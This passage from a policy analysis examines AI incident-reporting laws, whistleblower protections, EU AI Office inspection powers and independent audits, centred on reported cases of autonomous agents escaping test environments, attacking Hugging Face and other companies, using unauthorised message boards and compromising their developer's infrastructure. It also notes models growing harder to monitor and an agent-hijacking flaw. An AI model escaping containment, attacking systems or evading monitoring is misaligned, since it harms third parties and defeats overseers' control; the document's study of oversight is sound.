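State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously in ways its user had not requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk under that bill too. New York's original RAISE Act used similar language, which the amended act replaced with California's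 definition.

A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but its built-in process for updates is narrower than that. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The public comment form on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page has a field for each definition and one for optional input. The law does not require a review of the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to take that up separately. OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local.

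Even with a better definition, the state would still need a way to find out whether companies comply with it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What Brussels knew

The attack fits the EU Code more easily, because the Code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI seems to have thought the Commission should know about the attack. Anthropic seems to have thought the same about its own incidents, announcing on 30 July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had privately informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public. The official did not give the dates, so outsiders cannot check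 whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

The companies did this before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. They may have wanted to start well with a new regulator. They also had little chance of keeping the incidents quiet, particularly OpenAI, whose victim had already gone public.

In November, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall view of how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. It had sent both companies further questions.

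Virkkunen's remarks are compatible with what the officials said in July, because a company can promptly report a high-profile incident and still miss others or decide that they do not qualify. She did not name the cases she had in mind, but one may be an incident from May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that it became public only months later, when Reuters linked it to OpenAI.

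Virkkunen also offered the explanation that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, which a deadline cannot fix. Anthropic's incidents are consistent with this. Anadolu Agency reported that they occurred in tests dating back to April, about three months before the announcement. A reporting duty depends on developers detecting incidents through monitoring, and in the United States they largely decide what to monitor.

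### Employees who speak up

An employee may notice a problem that the company has missed or would rather not report. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act, such as a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the framework. It also protects those who report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

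The Institute for Law & AI explains that California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation, including violations of the many new duties SB 53 created. For dangers that involve no violation, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", the staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to fix the problem. The Attorney General may forward their reports to the same recipients as incident reports, and must publish anonymised information about these reports every year from January 2027.

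Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to tell the Attorney General about the irregular activity in May. The law would have protected them, whatever their job, if they had good reason to think the company was breaking its own safety framework. If their concern was just that the agents were dangerous, the law would have protected them only if they were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe the danger was on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A contractor running the tests would have had no protection in either case, unless a court decided that the contractor was legally an employee.

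The narrow definition of an incident makes this worse. An employee who reports that the company hid an incident is safest if the company had a duty to disclose it. Under the emergency office's reading, OpenAI had no such duty after the Hugging Face attack.

Critics say the law covers too few people. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in the September 2025 amendments. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses or to evaluate their safety. The law does not protect outside evaluation firms from retaliation either.

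The criticism is strongest for these outsiders. For the companies' own staff, much depends on how courts interpret "covered employee". The whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to model weights that leads to property damage. Anyone who works on information security arguably helps to address that risk, so "covered employee" could include a large share of a company's staff, or only a small safety team. Employees have to decide whether to speak up before a court settles the question.

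The business groups argued that existing law was enough and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective. The phrase is vague, but this mostly hurts the employee, who loses protection if a court finds their belief in the danger unreasonable.

The remedies are also uneven. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can also order the company to stop the retaliation and pay the employee's legal fees.

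MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also notes that the RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections. This matters less than it seems because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors and lets people report dangers to public health and safety even when no law is broken. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors, and whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

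### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided the same mountain. That crew had told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA.

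The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that pilots, controllers and others could confidentially report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs it, because pilots would have been reluctant to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts may phone the person who filed a report for details before removing anything that identifies them, and they send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty if someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, but crimes and accidents do not qualify. People have filed more than two million reports.

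Nobody can say how many accidents this has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons, and because most reports are voluntary, their number does not show how often a problem occurs. But the system clearly does collect warnings of the kind that United's pilots had and TWA's did not.

Except in cases of deception, the American AI laws require a report only after someone has been hurt, so they don't cover near misses. A developer that voluntarily reports a near miss gets no protection, and the emergency office may forward the report to agencies that could use it against the developer. Aviation avoids this problem by keeping mandatory accident reports separate from confidential reports of near misses, and an AI law could do the same.

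Confidentiality would be harder to preserve for frontier developers, however. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of others. In January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. If a report about 1,200 agents left out the company's name, anyone who followed the industry could still identify it.

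### Chemical releases and injury logs

By contrast, the Toxics Release Inventory relies on publicity. Congress created it in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. American plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures by plant. Over roughly the first decade, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by close to half.

Some of the pressure came from investors. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most on the news later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. These results suggest that investors learned something new from the figures and that managers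 cared how investors reacted.

The reported cuts were not always real, though. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, could check the inventory only because government air monitors provided separate readings. They found that large reported drops did not always match the monitor readings, and that the figures for lead and nitric acid in particular looked inaccurate.

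Like the inventory, California's public reports name the company, but developers describe their risks in their own terms, so investors cannot compare two risk summaries the way they compare pounds of lead. The state's annual incident reports will contain official information but omit the companies' names, so a developer with a bad record will not suffer for it in the market.

A count of reports can be very misleading, as workplace injuries show. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, studied 38 contractors on a large construction project. They compared the injuries for which workers sought treatment, which a shared insurance programme recorded, with the logs that each company kept for the federal safety agency. Companies left 47% of reportable injuries out of their logs where workers rated the safety climate as good, and 81% where workers rated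 it as poor.

A careless contractor could therefore look safer on paper than a careful one. The study covered a single project and injuries that are much more common than AI incidents, so its percentages do not apply to AI. But the same bias is likely, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents to report than one that does not. If California's first annual report lists few or no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether little went wrong, companies failed to notice problems, or the problems fell outside the definition.

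## Inspection and information requests by public authorities

If a developer reports few incidents, officials may want to check whether few happened or others never became known. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and answers from developers and to test their models with access that the developers have to provide. By early December it had sent two rounds of questions but had apparently not announced any test under the new powers.

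### From dialogue to orders

The AI Act sets out the powers in four articles: Article 91 on information, Article 92 on evaluations, Article 93 on corrective measures and Article 101 on fines. Informal talks are a step below these powers.

| Step | When the AI Office can take it | What the provider must do | Safeguards for the provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal dialogue | At any time | Nothing | It can decline to take part |
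| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or when the Act's scientific panel makes a reasoned request | Supply the information by the deadline | The request states its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for wrong answers |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level | Give technical access to the model | The AI Office first consults a board of member states and gives reasons; outside experts must be independent |
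| Request for measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate"; for safety mitigations, only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern | Carry out the measure | The provider may offer commitments in a dialogue, which the Commission can accept and make binding |

The AI Office started informal talks in August 2025, a year before it could enforce anything. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough. Talks make sense while both sides are still working out what good practice looks like, and an engineer will probably explain an odd test result more frankly in a meeting than a lawyer would in a letter. But a provider can be slow or vague in these talks without breaking any rule, and outsiders don't learn what it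 promised.

The Commission can formally request the documents that the Act already requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The maximum fine for not answering is the same as for breaking the safety duties, so a provider gains little by hiding a violation this way, though it could still benefit if officials don't know what to ask.

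The European Commission can ask for much more in an evaluation. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets it ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission must specify the access it wants in a formal decision, and that access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

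The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, as far as necessary to keep them confidential. A provider that could read the test questions could train its next model to pass them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may object to the choice. The Commission need not reject everyone who has had such a contract, which helps because many experienced evaluators have probably worked for one of the big developers.

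None of these articles expressly lets officials enter a developer's offices to inspect a model. However, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises an AI system, meaning a product built on a model, whose provider also made the underlying model, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. ChatGPT is such a system. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) may be referring to this power when it reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff. It is unclear whether officials investigating ChatGPT could also ask how OpenAI contains its unreleased models.

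Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the formal powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the AI Office can skip steps. It can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first requesting information, for instance after the scientific panel raises an alert. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures based on a first impression that a provider has broken the law.

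Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties without evaluating the model, but it can require safety mitigations only after the AI Office has evaluated it. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, which is more drastic. A court might well read an evaluation requirement into the words "necessary and appropriate".

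### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen published that weekend, which The Star quotes in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

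The requests were almost certainly compulsory, although the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it replies with false information. Mondaq describes the same arrangement for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones. It obliges the provider to answer, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not. A report in the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), based on an interview with Virkkunen, also describes requests to several Chinese companies as binding.

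More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. This figure is a poor measure of safety oversight, because the requests came in two sets, one on copyright and training data and the other on safety. According to Mondaq, the copyright set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. The safety set went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission has not said how many, but the number is probably small, since few providers have systemic-risk duties. Virkkunen has named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

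The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The answers should show, for instance, how often companies rely on the EU Code's exceptions to outside evaluation.

In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). He also said the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. An evaluation under Article 92 would have to run either in such an environment or on the developer's own servers.

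ECO reports that by November the companies had answered and the AI Office was analysing the replies. Nobody has published them. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments. ECO and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) report that it asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in Europe, which models had escaped, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The AI Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, requests for information will become less useful, because developers will know less about what their own models are doing.

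The AI Office was slow to ask about specific incidents. On 31 July an official said that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its detailed questions 14 weeks later. Informal talks continued in the meantime, so officials may have known more than the delay suggests.

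Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, called the requests to the two companies an investigation. Virkkunen was more careful in November, saying that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could still open investigations. As of early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against any provider of general-purpose models.

Some campaigners want faster enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the requests by using the AI Office's stronger powers, starting with evaluations. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about things like compute and test results. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise an earlier letter, said the first three to six months would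 probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Enforcement of the EU's rules for large online platforms gives some support to both sides. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, and Christoph believes this made other platforms take compliance more seriously. But none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, so a lack of fines by December 2026 would be normal. The lack of proceedings is more worrying if Christoph is right about their effect.

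### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The incidents the AI Office was asking about happened while developers were testing their models. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts say the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

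Much of the text supports the lawyers' position. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) points out that Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) likewise excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and neither provision makes an exception for tests that go wrong.

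The Commission's stronger argument is that some of the Act's duties start before release. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and Article 55 requires them to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. The Commission could also argue that the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in the real world. This argument is weaker because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside.

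For a model that never goes on sale, the lawyers probably have the stronger case. If the model was already on the European market when the developer tested it, the exclusion for work before marketing hardly helps the developer. If the model goes on sale later, the developer must then comply, according to the recital. The dispute may therefore depend on which models were involved, when they went on the market and whether anyone in the EU was affected. The November questions cover the first and last of these.

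Even if the official is right, the Act would start to apply only after the developer had lost control of a test. A regulator that wants to prevent escapes would need to check the test environment before the test begins. The Code partly covers this, because signatories agree to secure unreleased models and assess their risks before release. However, a company can withdraw from the Code.

### Testing by agreement

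Before August 2026, the AI Office could test a model only if the developer agreed. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not made a similar offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no power to regulate, had already tested Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

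The UK institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. It also tries to break the models' safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does similar work with an emphasis on national security. In late 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

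Developers largely set the terms of these tests. They decide which version of a model to share, for how long and with which safeguards turned off, and they negotiate what the testers may publish. Neither institute approves releases. Testers don't need permission to evaluate a model that anyone can download, so CAISI could evaluate models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025.

The institutes' findings have led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can operate a web browser. By combining these flaws with a trick on the model itself, an attacker could take control of the agent's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some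 of the reports led to engineering changes.

There seems to be no public case where a finding by either institute stopped or delayed a release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version. The account of the fixes comes from OpenAI, so it might omit any warnings that OpenAI ignored. Either institute could publish a warning, but it depends on the developer for access to the next model.

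The AI Office can now demand access, but it may get less help than the institutes do. Developers have a reason to assist the institutes, which give them expert security testing for free and cannot fine them. A developer facing an Article 92 evaluation will probably involve its lawyers and explain no more than it must. The implementing regulation forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an evaluation, but it would be hard to prove that an engineer had simply been unhelpful.

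### Supervising developers like banks

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, wants governments to oversee AI developers continuously, the way they oversee banks. In addition to enforcing fixed rules, bank supervisors review internal documents, interview employees at all levels, assess new products before launch and require changes when they see something worrying. Wills defines supervision as this combination of access to non-public information and discretion over how to act on it.

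A law would prohibit certain AI activities, such as training a model above some compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start by receiving regular reports on the developer's activities and tests. They could then ask for more information or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

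Wills argues that this suits a field where the worst risks are still speculative and rules quickly become outdated. The government could build expertise and get early warnings without committing to detailed rules too soon. Supervisors would also learn how a company uses its unreleased models. This would help with cases the AI Act arguably does not cover, because the supervisor would already be involved when a risky test began.

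The AI Office holds informal dialogues that somewhat resemble supervision, but it cannot insist on attending a developer's meetings, and developers do not need a licence to train a model. Wills also lists several risks of the approach and responds to them fairly briefly.

Capture is the risk that supervisors come to defer to the companies they oversee. It is greater if the companies know more and pay far more. Wills replies that government can attract talented people by offering public service and real decision-making authority. The UK institute's recruitment from leading developers gives this some support, but officials may still go easy on a company that could be their next employer. Rules on when officials may change jobs would help, but they could make hiring harder.

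**Arbitrary decisions.** Discretion lets supervisors respond in proportion to a problem, but it can also lead them to treat similar companies differently. Banking provides unusually good evidence because some American banks alternate between state and federal supervisors on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared how the two rated the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded them almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Wills relies on careful design and good hiring to limit such problems. Written reasons and a right to appeal would also help, although they slow supervisors down.

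Supervisors who hold secrets about the most capable models would attract hackers. Wills rightly calls for robust security but isn't very specific. Supervisors could lower the risk by examining sensitive material on the developer's own systems. The EU's implementing regulation seems to allow this, since it lists "internal access" as an option.

Wills also mentions the objections that supervision could expand in scope, create uncertainty for companies and let supervisors block useful innovations. To keep the scope from expanding, Wills proposes limiting supervision to the developers of the most capable models and to the most serious risks. Wills concludes that none of the objections defeats the proposal.

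Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix its weaknesses. Those staff had the access and discretion that Wills recommends. Designers of AI supervision should probably worry about such inaction at least as much as about overzealous officials.

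The AI Office's ability to supervise developers closely depends partly on its staff. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports that some time before August 2026 the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. McNeil reports that the Commission then added 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, which is unlikely, it would have about 80 staff, fewer than the 100 that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had asked for. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

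The AI Office also gets outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. For comparison, the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Forty specialists might be enough for perhaps 10 developers, but some of them must also read Model Reports, handle incident reports and prepare legal cases.

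### Two experiments with inspections

Regulators tend to inspect firms they suspect, so simply comparing inspected firms with other firms could make inspections look useless or even harmful. Two studies avoided this problem because firms were selected at random for an inspection or an extra one.

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of employers in dangerous industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible ones that the agency had not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. They counted injuries from workers'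 compensation claims, which are more reliable than the logs companies keep for the regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) reported a less encouraging result in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants, with the extra visits assigned at random within that group. Compliance improved only slightly.

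The researchers blame poor targeting. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, they visited the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year and about half of all plants less than once a year. The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters, which were the main targets of severe penalties such as closure. Using the experiment and a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, the researchers estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

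The two results are compatible. The Californian study mostly measured the effect of inspecting workplaces that would otherwise have gone uninspected. In Gujarat, the regulator already knew roughly where the worst polluters were, so the extra visits mostly went to plants with less to find. The firms' incentives also differed. Injuries raise an employer's insurance costs, so an inspector who points out a dangerous machine may save the firm money. But a plant that cleans its smoke pays for equipment that mainly benefits its neighbours, and a plant that only moderately exceeded the limit had little reason to expect a severe penalty.

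A small team of AI regulators can contact every frontier developer, so its main choice is what to check within each firm, not which firms to visit. A developer may run thousands of evaluations and keep millions of agent logs, and officials can examine only a few of them. The Gujarat result suggests that experienced officials should choose many of these checks themselves. This requires staff who can recognize a suspicious log, and the AI Office may not have enough of them yet.

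Random checks would still help officials estimate how often agents break their rules. If the AI Office picked 200 agent runs at random from the past month, the developer could not prepare for the selection. The sample would probably miss the rarest and worst cases, and officials need tips, incident reports and their own judgement to find those.

A frontier developer's incentives are somewhere between those of the Californian employers and the Gujarati plants. It would want to know about a flaw that lets hackers into its product, as OpenAI did when CAISI found one, but it would be less pleased to hear that it should delay a profitable model. An inspection that calls for a delay is unlikely to change much unless the developer expects the regulator to act on it.

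## Independent auditors

A regulator with too few specialists can require developers to hire independent auditors. The developer pays for the audit, so it costs the state little, and it can take place every year whether or not officials suspect a problem. Under a confidentiality agreement, a company may also show an auditor information that it would fight to keep out of government files. The auditor then publishes a conclusion that customers, insurers and officials can use without seeing that information. But an auditor cannot order a company to change anything, and it usually depends on that company for its fee.

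*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that audits could give. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess the properties of one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper puts the best current practice at the lowest level and says the top two are not yet feasible. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, which makes their modest view of what audits can do today more credible.

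### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety framework, or whether the framework is good enough. To check compliance at OpenAI, for example, an auditor would read the minutes of the company's Safety Advisory Group and interview its members. To judge the framework itself, the auditor would have to test whether the safeguards can withstand a skilled attacker, and would need some standard for how much protection is enough.

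A developer with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance audit, and Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks weak. Such audits are still useful. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could only say that it saw no sign of the additional safeguards. An auditor could have checked whether they existed, but would still have had to choose between two readings of the framework.

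### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require large developers to undergo a compliance audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by subcontracting the technical work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that does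 other business with the developer may audit it. The act also doesn't limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, or stop the auditor's staff from taking jobs with the developer.

The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the act. It can require auditors to read these materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The act does not expressly let auditors interview staff or test a model themselves, though an auditor could refuse to sign a report unless allowed to do so.

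In the report, the auditor states whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the responsible managers have real authority. This goes somewhat beyond checking compliance, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework's thresholds and safeguards are adequate.

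The audit covers one section of the act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, summarise internal risks and avoid misleading statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would look at how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to describe this, but the act does not require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

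Only the developer is certain to have the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The final text doesn't support the National Law Review's description of the state as receiving full reports. Officials can ask for access, but the developer may still make the redactions the act permits. Another provision exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public records requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps in a lawsuit. Normally, though, officials will learn little more from the audit than the public does.

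### California's two laws and the federal bill

California enacted two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

The text of the first law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Auditors register by describing their services, credentials and methods. The state does not test their competence, and it must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The law's rules on conduct are more detailed than those in Illinois:

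- Auditors may not audit work that they designed, carried out or ran for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited matter at the client in the past 12 months.
- People conducting an audit may not negotiate for or accept a job with the client until it is over.
- The report must disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access.

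The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped this rule. The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

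The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a more select group called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the state must decide how auditors can apply for this status and on what grounds they can lose it. Applicants must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI, so they should be able to judge adequacy as well as compliance. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft defined both kinds of audit, one of compliance with state law and the other against an "advanced safety standard", but the final definition covers only compliance.

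SB 813 gives developers one modest reason to have an audit anyway. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits nationally, according to the National Law Review. It had not become law by early December 2026. Illinois would let developers follow a federal regime instead of its own only if that regime required comparable audits. The federal audits would have to cover incident reporting, even though the Illinois audit mostly leaves it out.

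### What OpenAI's reviewers agreed not to examine

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms unusually clearly. Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' actions and reasoning, including one that OpenAI had added. OpenAI limited the period covered to between 26 June and 13 July. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

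The review's terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Greenblatt (2026), one of the reviewers, pointed out in a post that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, both of which were outside the agreed scope.

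| Question | In scope? | What a reader can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agents do, and why? | Yes, up to 13 July | A detailed account with small gaps in the data |
| Were OpenAI's safeguards adequate? | No | They failed to contain the agents, but the review does not explain why |
| How far did agents get into OpenAI's systems? | No | Only what OpenAI has said |
| Was the attack part of a wider pattern? | No | Probably, from what OpenAI's researchers told the reviewers, who did not investigate further |
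| Will OpenAI's fixes work? | No | Nothing |

Even within the agreed scope, the reviewers depended on OpenAI. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. They had far too much to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Greenblatt estimates that the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents' activity. The reviewers found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

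OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The reviewers were allowed to say whether they considered a redaction important, and reported having no undisclosed disagreements about redactions. They also wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their openness about this makes the report more trustworthy, but it also shows that a reviewer can depend on a developer without being paid by it.

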